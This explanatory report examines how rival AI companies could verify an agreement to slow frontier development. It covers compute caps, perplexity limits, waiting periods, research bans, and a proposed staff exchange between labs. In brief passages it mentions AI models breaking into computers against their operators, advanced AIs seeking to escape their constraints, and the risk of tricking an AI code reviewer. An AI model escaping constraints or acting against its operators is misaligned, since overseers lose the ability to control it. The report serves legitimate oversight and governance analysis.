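# Checking that rival AI companies keep an agreement to slow down: staff exchanges, inspectors and other methods

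## What has to be checked when AI companies agree to slow down

A small number of companies, called frontier developers, build the most capable AI models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI) in the United States. Chinese developers are some months behind. During 2026 many of the people who run these companies said publicly that AI might soon improve faster than anyone can make it safe, and that the industry should be able to slow down. They call this pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping. An agreement to pace is worth little unless each company can tell whether the others are keeping it. Verification means gathering the evidence a company needs to judge whether another is keeping the agreement.

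The difficulty starts with incentives. A developer may prefer a joint slowdown to a race and still keep racing, because the worst outcome for it is to slow down alone. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the reporters put it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow together but whoever slows alone risks commercial and strategic defeat. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) adds that the lone company's sacrifice would buy nothing, since the rest would carry on and the world would be no safer. (Whether self-interested firms might slow down anyway is a question that *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) treats with a formal model of two racing firms.)

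The one precedent is not encouraging. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme technological risks, called on all AI labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes this to mistrust, since no lab could be confident that the others would follow. Mistrust is probably only part of the explanation. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down made little sense at the time because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. If he is right, good checks alone would not have produced a pause.

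### The offers of 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gave the clearest sign that checks might change a company's behaviour. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described how much of Anthropic's development work its own model, Claude, now does. They warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems are used to build more capable AI systems in a repeating cycle. If the means of checking existed, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The checks would have to establish that developers elsewhere in the world had stopped or slowed, and that nobody was using the slowdown to get ahead in secret. Favaro and Clark thought this harder than ordinary arms control, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, its inputs have many innocent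 uses, and whoever cheats could take the lead.

"Expect" is weaker than "promise", and the offer requires nothing of Anthropic until someone can do the checking. A sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because it says one rival or another will always refuse. The complaint is fair up to a point, but it is also a reason to build the checks, since without them nobody could find out whether Anthropic meant the offer.

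In July, employees of rival AI companies signed a joint request titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 28 July (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and 1,224 a day later, by the blogger thezvi's count (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories write that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that they do not want a pause but are worried about how the technology is advancing (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

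OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and several chief scientists signed it. Support among staff was lower. About 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed, according to a count that thezvi reproduces, which uses LinkedIn headcounts. xAI was conspicuously missing. The signatories also disagreed on what the tools should be. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he prefers having a plan to panicking.

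Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace by mid-September. The latest position of Anthropic's chief executive is more qualified than the June statement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "infeasible and undesirable" but still wants to slow it. This casts some doubt on the offer to pause, though the offer to slow down still stands.

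In the same essay he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rival can't confirm the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the actual one. A delay of some kind probably happened, since the company mentioned one in its share prospectus in October, where a false statement carries legal risk, but the prospectus doesn't give rivals a way to check.

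### How a frontier model is made, and what leaves traces

How companies make AI models determines what an inspector could look for. Here, "inspector" means anyone who checks on behalf of another party or the public, whether a rival's employee, an independent evaluator or an official. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, which a company produces by running an enormous calculation on specialised chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists three main inputs: computing power ("compute"), data, and algorithms, which are the methods that turn compute and data into a capable model.

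Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model acquires its basic abilities by learning from a huge body of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes this as the slowest and most expensive stage. In post-training, the company trains the model further, for instance by rewarding good answers, so that it follows instructions and can carry out long tasks.

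Anthropic describes two kinds of work that people do around these stages. Engineers write code, build the infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run and interpret the results. AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own, now do a good part of both. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. Its staff also gave a group of agents the open research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored attempts by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, humans chose the problem and wrote the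 scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, so the agents are still some way from running a laboratory on their own.

Some of these ingredients are much easier for an outsider to notice than others. According to Scher, chips and data centres are the only input with a notable physical footprint. Data and algorithms are files. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. Eight H100s fit in one server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

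Cheating with only small experiments has a limit, because many ideas that do well in them fail in large ones. A developer who wants to advance the frontier therefore has to test ideas on many more chips, which an inspector has a better chance of detecting. Nobody has publicly established how much this limits cheating.

Research staff also leave evidence, because they keep notes and have colleagues. Scher puts the number who matter to frontier development at thousands or tens of thousands, few enough to keep track of. AI agents weaken this source of evidence. Anyone who holds the weights can copy them, and Scher considers them considerably harder to detect than human researchers. An $18,000 experiment would go unnoticed in the ordinary traffic of a large data centre. However, closely monitoring software raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

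For example, Amodei acknowledges in his notes that smaller-scale research continued during Anthropic's delay, according to UA.News. An inspector who found no pre-training run under way would have confirmed the delay as Anthropic declared it, but would still know little about how much better the next run will be.

### Checking a declaration, and checking that it is complete

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. The first is to confirm that what a party has declared is true and within the rules, meaning that the company trained its models in the way it claims and that those models have the properties the agreement requires. The second is to confirm that the party has declared everything. To do this, an inspector must account for all the work that known data centres did and rule out undeclared chips, whether in data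 centres or in scattered collections.

Suppose a company has agreed to train nothing larger than its current model. It declares two data centres and lists every job that ran there in the last quarter. To test whether the entries are true, an inspector picks a job and checks that its records, code and resulting model are consistent. The inspector has a specific claim to check, and an honest company has good reason to help.

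Checking that the list is complete is harder outside the two declared buildings than inside them. Inside, the number of chips, the hours they ran and the power they drew should match the jobs on the list, and the company should have to explain any gap. Outside, the inspector has no total to check against. The company might have rented chips under another name or in another country, and accurate paperwork about the declared sites wouldn't reveal it. Finding a hidden site would show that the list is incomplete, but if a search finds nothing, the inspector can only estimate how likely it was to find a hidden site if there was one. This is also a problem for honest companies, because no document they could hand over would prove that they have no other chips.

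Scher lists 28 ways of checking compliance with restrictions on AI research. For declared organisations, he mostly proposes auditing methods, such as resident inspectors, code review, record-keeping and signed statements from employees. For covert projects, he relies more on investigative methods, such as whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants and sting operations.

Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months. They are fairly optimistic that states could eventually manage both tasks at that scale, though they expect people to get around the chip-based methods until research on those methods has advanced substantially. The scheme does not cover small experiments, so an agreement that also restricted research would need other evidence.

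### Compliance checks and safety evaluations

A compliance check looks for forbidden projects, while a safety evaluation tests whether a particular model is dangerous, for example whether it would help someone make a biological weapon or would itself break into computers against its operator's wishes. A company could violate a pacing agreement by training a model that turns out to be harmless, or keep the agreement while selling a dangerous one. A safety evaluator needs access to the model, but someone checking compliance needs to see what the company is doing besides the model it has chosen to present.

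Most of the outside access that AI companies offer in 2026 is for safety evaluation. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) describes an executive order of early June that set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the US government confidential access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies that had signed an accord with the White House agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety. The officials and the auditor could both do this work well without ever learning of a second training run. Amodei has also committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, whose role is closer to a compliance check because he wants them to verify commitments as well as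 assess models.

The distinction is less clear when the rule itself refers to a test. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to measure how far a model would increase access to weapons of mass destruction before deploying it widely. An inspector then has to confirm that the developer ran the test properly and on the right model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats the authenticity of model evaluations as a separate goal, alongside locating compute and confirming that known compute is not running a large training job. Evaluations can also point to undeclared work. One of Scher's 28 methods is to test models for capability gains that the declared work cannot explain.

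Baker and colleagues concede that even a company that complies perfectly may produce a dangerous model. An inspector may establish that the company trained the model with fewer than a certain number of operations, but this doesn't establish that the model is safe.

### Who can check whom

Under Anthropic's June statement, AI companies would check each other. A competitor's engineers know better than almost anyone what a hidden training effort would look like, but they are also the people the inspected company most wants to keep its methods from. It is also unclear whether competitors can legally agree to hold back their products.

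An independent body is less of a commercial threat than a rival. Amodei's plan of September 2026 starts with third-party evaluators such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and only then moves on to coordination among companies and among states. Scher points to a precedent in nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American plant since 1978. What an independent body can see depends on its powers. An evaluator invited by the company cannot demand entry to a building the company has never mentioned, but a regulator with a warrant might be able to. This may be one reason the labs, in Nolan's account, want neutral, government-backed guidance to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules.

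States can also monitor rivals without their permission, while companies have little that compares to a national intelligence service. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates methods that a country can use unilaterally from those that require the other side to admit inspectors or accept conditions on its hardware. States also matter because a pact among American companies would not bind Chinese ones, and fear of losing the lead to China limits how far the American companies will slow down.

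*Who Can Say No?* reports that Amodei thinks the higher forms of global agreement are unlikely. In response, it cites the example of 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Favaro and Clark also cite the 1987 treaty, but they add that such arrangements took decades to build and that there will not be that much time with AI. A formal right to inspect may not be enough either. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a short-notice challenge inspection of any facility in another member state, which may not refuse, but Scher notes that no state has ever used this right.

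## Rules that an inspector can check

How much an inspector can check depends on how the rule is worded. A promise to "slow down" is too vague to check, but if a company promises to start no training run above a stated size before a stated date, an inspector can compare that with records of what the company's chips did. Recent proposals contain four main kinds of rule: caps on compute, limits on how capable a model may be, waiting periods before a new model may help build the next one, and bans on certain research. The rules that track the danger most closely are not the easiest to check.

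### Caps on compute

A compute cap limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. Its draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or other chips with the same total computing power, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

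The two limits fit together reasonably well. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at peak, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. Somebody with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore do a run that needed approval, but could hardly complete a forbidden one.

These caps are low by the standards of existing models. Training took about 4×10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5×10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and the treaty would ban training runs of either size. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous.

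An inspector needs the company's records, mainly logs of which chips worked on which job and for how long. To estimate the computation used in training, the inspector multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation (the share of that speed they achieved) and the running time. The inspector can make a second estimate from the size of the model and its training data, because training a language model usually takes about six operations per weight in use for each token, or fragment of text, in the data. A model that uses a trillion weights and learns from 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations (FLOP) to train. If the estimate from the logs is much lower, the company needs to explain the difference.

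The inspector and the company can still disagree about what counts as one run. A company might stop below the cap and later resume from the same weights, calling this a new run. To address this, the cap can apply to all the compute that went into a model and its ancestors, provided the company must record which weights each run started from. The rule also has to specify whether the total includes post-training, and whether it includes the compute older models used to generate training data for the new one.

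### An example with two companies

The following example is illustrative. Companies A and B each declare 200,000 chips and agree to start no training run above 10^26 FLOP for six months. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40% of that, or 4×10^14. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so one chip gets through about 3.1×10^21 operations in that time. A forbidden run lasting 90 days would need about 32,000 chips, or 16% of a declared fleet. The same arithmetic gives the figures for other runs:

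| Size of run | Duration | Chips needed | Share of 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 90 days | 32,000 | 16% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 6 months | 16,000 | 8% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 15 days | 194,000 | 97% |
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's cap) | 90 days | 320 | 0.16% |

Company A could break this agreement without a secret building, by using a sixth of the chips it has already declared and describing the work as answering customers. Company B's inspector therefore has to know what the declared chips are doing as well as how many there are. The inspector would need continuous records, because nearly the whole fleet working together could finish a forbidden run in about two weeks, between quarterly visits. A later section explains how inspectors count chips and check their workloads.

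A stricter cap is also harder to verify. Suppose the inspector can account for A's chips to within 5%, which leaves 10,000 chips uncertain. The inspector would still notice a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP, but could miss those 10,000 chips doing 30 times the computation at MIRI's threshold in the same period. MIRI's cap would therefore need much finer monitoring of large data centres than A and B's cap does.

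Suppose that in the second month A's researchers find a method that produces the same model with half the compute. Without breaking any rule, A can now use just under 10^26 FLOP to train a model that would have taken twice the cap when the two companies signed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect models trained at their threshold to be more capable, "potentially much more" so, by the time a treaty takes effect. An older talk, *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, includes a guess that software improvements of all kinds, rather than extra compute, had driven about half of AI progress over the preceding five years.

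Post-training weakens the cap further. A could take a model it finished before the agreement and spend the six months teaching it to reason at length and carry out longer tasks. None of this work would count under a cap on pre-training alone, and even a cap on all training might leave A plenty of room, depending on how large the old model was. On the historical evidence, this gap is serious. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, thezvi concludes from OpenAI's own figures that the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

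A and B could lower the cap as methods improve, but each cut makes the inspector's job harder. If they halve the cap, a forbidden 90-day run takes up only 8% of the fleet.

### Limits on measured capability

The other option is to limit what comes out of training. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a test text that it has not seen before and, at each step, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the text has N tokens, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that really came next, then:

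perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

A lower perplexity is better. A model that gives the right token a probability of 1/2 at one step and 1/8 at the next has a perplexity of 4 over the two steps, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which is the cross-entropy loss they try to reduce in pre-training.

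GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI reports that transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged below 0.8. Pachocki expects more new abilities to emerge between 0.70 and 0.68, but he does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

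He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. One example he gives of the progress needed is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he has not proposed a figure or a date for the first limit.

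For pre-training, measuring perplexity solves the problem that A's better method created. A method that gets more out of each chip lowers perplexity even when the FLOP count stays the same. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considers perplexity "directionally much better than just compute".

Pachocki himself lists four difficulties, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces. Developers use different test sets and train on different mixtures of data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It also misses advances outside pre-training, such as step-by-step reasoning, which makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Finally, nobody knows how low the score can go. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss will never reach zero. As models approach the unknown floor,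 smaller improvements in the score will mean larger increases in intelligence.

The omission of post-training is probably the most damaging of these for a pacing agreement. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are almost three years apart and score nearly the same. A limit agreed in 2023 and set a little below GPT-4's score would have stopped little that OpenAI built in those years apart from GPT-4.5, a larger model. A perplexity limit would have done more in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's analysis of OpenAI's 13 published scores, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. In Don't Worry About the Vase, thezvi relays this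 concern and doubts it, but OpenAI concedes that its test set is small.

OpenAI holds both the models and the test set, which comes from its own codebase, so a rival cannot repeat the measurement. Even if companies used the same text, their models would divide it into tokens differently, and averages per token would not be comparable. Averaging per character would fix that, but a model trained on similar code would still score better on OpenAI's code.

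An inspector could avoid some of these problems with a private test set of newly written text. The inspector would have to run the test personally, because a company close to a limit benefits from a worse score. The test needs the model that comes out of pre-training, which companies seldom release. thezvi suggests starting less ambitiously, by comparing each company's models only with its own earlier ones. A rule based on this comparison might allow every developer the same improvement per year, but a developer that is behind would then have to stay behind.

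### Waiting periods

Amodei's essay of November 2026 proposes that Anthropic wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security staff may use the model immediately. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for legislation. The aim, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, is to keep a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, before AI becomes able to build successors without people.

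Anthropic's 14-day rule restricts who may use one particular model and for what, but lets the training chips keep working. To check it, an inspector needs the date training ended and a log of every job that used the model in the following two weeks, both of which Anthropic holds. Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) at one point wrongly summarises the rule as a 14-day pause "between training models". An inspector could check a pause of that kind by looking at whether the training chips were busy. Michael Sellitto, who heads Anthropic's policy work in the Asia-Pacific region, said in December that the rule would need a way to be verified. Tech Trenches complains that Amodei's essay does not mention anyone checking the 14 days or recording which jobs used the model.

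Even a complete log would leave room for argument. Training has no clear end, because a company can use an early version of a model while post-training continues. The rule could cover every version from the start of training, so that an early version gives no head start. Someone must also decide which models advance the frontier or, in the proposed law, which are "significantly more capable". The hardest judgment is whether a job was capability research or safety research. At present Anthropic decides, though Amodei suggests in his essay that an evaluator could. A company could make the log more useful by restricting the new model to named safety teams and labelling any code or data the model produces, so that an inspector can see whether it is used to build the next model.

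Even perfect compliance might not delay superintelligence by much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays were this short because researchers kept working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. These results come from a single model of a very uncertain process, but they are far short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might add.

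### Bans on kinds of research

MIRI's draft adds a ban on research because algorithms could still improve under a compute cap. The ban covers work that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification, such as ways of training on chips too scattered for anyone to find. An inspector has to rely on code, notes and internal messages, which the company holds, and on what its researchers know, because there is no single quantity to measure.

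A ban on autonomous AI research, in which AI systems do the work without people directing it, is especially hard to define. The agents that Anthropic set to work on supervising stronger models were doing safety research, but largely on their own, and a loosely worded ban might or might not cover them. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement. Parekh describes three stages. AI first helps the people who run the research, then does most of the work under supervision, and finally builds its successor without human involvement. He calls only the last stage recursive self-improvement and thinks the industry is now at the second.

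*Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, supports laws against letting AI control the development of its successors with little human oversight. But it warns against treating every use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, because the field has long used AI this way. If legislators accept that argument, an inspector has to judge how much control people have over the development, which is harder than finding out whether a company used AI at all.

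A rule might instead limit how far AI speeds up research. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's model-building work in August 2026, up from roughly zero at the start of the year. METR, which had access to Anthropic from August to October, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). With an estimate that wide, an inspector could not tell whether a company had exceeded a limit of, say, double the earlier pace. Rivals would have even less evidence. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors.

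Whether a company has obeyed a rule of "no autonomous AI research" is a matter of opinion, but an inspector could check a narrower rule that no AI agent may start a training experiment on more than a stated number of chips without a named person's approval. The inspector could tell from the job records whether somebody approved each experiment, but not whether that person understood it. A researcher who approves hundreds of experiments a day probably doesn't. To find out, an inspector would have to talk to the researchers, so MIRI's draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce its research ban.

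## Exchanging staff between rival companies

An inspector who has to judge how much control people have over AI research needs to understand how the researchers work. Most people who understand this are employees of the companies that would sign a pacing agreement. In a staff exchange, each company would place a few of these employees inside its rivals to watch the work and report whether the host was keeping the agreement.

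Nobody seems to have published a detailed design for such an exchange. None of the 28 methods that Scher lists involves swapping staff, and the full-time auditors he proposes would come from an international authority. Proposals that give rivals a role have them examine each other's models. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* reports that in July 2026 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, suggested that the leading developers hold a call every few weeks about safety and security problems. He also wanted each developer to let its competitors test new models before release for dangers such as help with biological weapons. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Les IA les plus avancées cherchent "à échapper à leurs contraintes"* (2026) adds that the competitors could publish any problem the developer left unfixed. By September Musk wanted three or four Chinese companies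 to take part too, but La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that xAI's rivals had not accepted the idea.

Under Musk's scheme, competitors would first see a model when it was nearly ready for release, long after any forbidden training run had ended. To check an agreement to slow down, visiting staff have to be present while the chips are running. The design below combines parts of other proposals, and no company has offered it.

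### A possible design

Take companies A and B again, with their six-month cap of 10^26 FLOP on any training run. Each sends 20 people to the other.

B wants to send its most capable people, while A wants to keep out those who would learn most from its research. As a compromise, B could nominate 30 people and A could reject up to ten without giving reasons. With an unlimited veto, A could reject everyone competent. The best candidates are probably engineers who run large chip clusters, because they can recognise a big training job and have less use for A's research ideas than a scientist would.

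Giving these visitors a view of the work is technically easy. AI companies constantly save logs of their experiments and computing jobs, and AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors could simply receive read-only access to those logs and to company messages. But each kind of record also tells a competitor something:

| What visitors see | What it can show | What a rival learns from it |
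|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler (the software that assigns chips to tasks) | The size, length and owner of each job on the declared chips | Research priorities, but little about methods |
| Budgets and purchase orders | Spending on chips or rentals that the company has not declared | Costs, suppliers and prices |
| Planning meetings | What managers intend to do next | Product plans and research strategy |
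| Code and experiment records | Whether a job is what its label claims | The methods themselves |

Visitors could start with the scheduler and the budgets and ask for code only when something looks wrong. A and B's cap would narrow the search a good deal, because a forbidden run needs about 16,000 chips even if it takes the full six months. The visitors could therefore begin with the few teams that use the most computing power. Under a stricter cap, they would have to look at many more jobs, and so at more of A's research.

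Some of the visitors should sit with the finance department. Baker and colleagues list the people who would know about a large undeclared computing project: researchers, procurement, legal and finance staff, workers who build and maintain data centres, and suppliers. A visitor who spends six months among researchers at a declared site may never meet any of the others.

The agreement would also have to name the systems that visitors can open. Amodei has proposed giving independent evaluators an employee's access, with a badge and a laptop. But AI companies already keep many of their own employees away from certain systems and training data, and OpenAI has recently tightened its limits, according to El Cronista's *La iniciativa de seguridad de los líderes de IA provoca divisiones internas*. A visitor with an ordinary employee's access might therefore never see the whole scheduler.

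Escorts are another difficulty. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes talks in October 2026 about how to stop outside evaluators from carrying secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion was to have employees of the company being evaluated observe the evaluators. A would surely ask to do the same with B's visitors. An escort would protect A's secrets, but would also hear every question and so learn what the visitors suspect, and A's staff may not speak freely in front of a colleague. Private interviews would help with both problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends holding interviews in neutral places with guarantees of privacy and safety, and estimates that states could arrange this within a year.

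Sooner or later A will want to expel someone. It may have a good reason, such as a visitor copying files, or it may have something to hide, and B can't tell which. If B responds by expelling A's visitors, neither company can see what the other is doing, and a company that wanted to cheat could provoke this on purpose. A better rule would let A remove a named person but require it to admit a replacement within, say, three days, while the logs keep running and stay open to the remaining visitors. The deadline has to be short because A's whole fleet could do a fifth of a forbidden run in three days. If A expelled the whole team and admitted no replacements, B would be entitled to treat this as a violation.

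### Keeping the exchange symmetrical

Exchanging equal numbers of visitors would not give equal coverage if the companies differ in size. Thezvi reproduces LinkedIn figures from July 2026 that show 5,567 people at Anthropic and 10,473 at OpenAI. Twenty visitors at each company would mean one for every 278 employees at Anthropic and one for every 524 at OpenAI. Chips and sites are probably a better basis than headcount for setting the number of visitors, since a company with five data centres needs more watching than one with as many employees but only two data centres.

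The agreement needs a minimum level of access that neither company can trade away. If each could refuse whatever the other refused, A could stop B from seeing its budgets simply by giving up its own access to B's.

Even with identical access, the company that is ahead gives away more. If company A's methods are four months ahead of company B's, B's visitors will learn more that is useful to them than A's visitors will. Letting visitors routinely see only schedulers and budgets reduces this loss but does not remove it. The leader might reasonably ask for something in return, or refuse to take part.

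### What visitors may tell their employer

The simplest arrangement is full reporting, in which B's visitors tell B whatever they see. B gets evidence that its own experts can examine, and A has to give explanations that satisfy people who know the subject. But B also learns A's research plans, product dates and costs. Few companies would accept this, and it would make the legal problems of cooperation between competitors much worse.

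Under verdict-only reporting, the visitors may send B just one of two messages, "compliant" or "not compliant". They could send one every week, with a missing message counting as an alarm, so that A gains nothing by cutting them off. B learns almost nothing about A's business, but it also can't tell how good the visitors' reasons are. Suppose B thinks there is a 5% chance that A is cheating. Suppose also that the visitors would report a cheat 80% of the time and would wrongly accuse an honest company 10% of the time. If the message is "not compliant", the probability that A is cheating is:

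(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

The accusation is more likely to be wrong than right, because honest companies are much more common than cheats in this example. If the visitors wrongly accused an honest company only 1% of the time, the probability that A is cheating would rise to 81%. The figures are invented, but B would be unwise to leave the agreement because of the accusation alone unless it had good reason to think false alarms were very rare. The message "compliant" is more useful, because it lowers the chance that A is cheating from 5% to about 1%.

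Verdict-only reporting also protects A less than it seems to, because the visitors still know what they saw when they return to B. Scher notes that secrets about algorithms are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. B could agree to keep returning visitors out of research for a year, though few good engineers would want to volunteer on those terms. Scher suggests having an AI system read the code and output only findings that bear on compliance. No visitor would then carry A's secrets home, but the companies would have to agree on whose AI to use. A would not want B's model reading its code, and B has little reason to trust A's. Scher adds that inspectors would need to confirm that the review happens every time it should and that nobody can trick the reviewing system.

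In the third arrangement, visitors report to a neutral body. The body would receive their evidence in full, ask A for an explanation, and tell B only the result unless it found a violation. It could therefore examine an accusation without giving A's secrets to B. This arrangement is also simpler when more than two companies take part. If each of five companies sent a team to each of the others, there would be 20 teams, whereas a neutral body could form five mixed teams, one for each host.

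Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a shared standards body in September 2026 but had not yet set one up, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. The companies wanted the body to test models before release, so it would need different powers to look for forbidden training runs.

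Having the visitors report to a neutral body looks like the best of these arrangements. But if that body pays them and they never go back to B, this is no longer a staff exchange, and the visitors are independent inspectors who used to work for a rival. Borrowing them from B for a year or two would keep their knowledge current, though B would still control their careers.

### Rivals as inspectors

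B's engineers run a fleet of chips much like A's, so they know roughly how many chips it takes to serve a given number of customers and can tell when an explanation makes no technical sense. They also want to find violations, because B falls behind if A cheats, whereas an evaluator that hopes A will hire it again has some reason to be lenient. A's managers have a reason to help B's engineers, because A's own visitors at B depend on B's cooperation for their daily work.

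Wanting to find a violation can also make a rival unfair. B's managers may want to leave the agreement, and a violation by A would give them a good excuse. Baker and colleagues similarly worry that paying whistleblowers could tempt employees to make false allegations. It would help to require every accusation to name a computing job, a date and a set of chips, so that someone who works for neither company can check it. This would work for a compute cap, but much less well if B claimed that a project labelled as safety research was really meant to improve A's next model.

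Copying is a more serious problem than false accusation, because it can happen even if everybody is honest. A visitor who learns that an approach failed at the host company can't forget it when colleagues at their own company propose the same thing. The companies in Reuters' account were already worried that evaluators from independent organisations would take proprietary information to rivals. One proposed safeguard was to stop evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. That safeguard can't be used in a staff exchange, because the visitor works for a rival.

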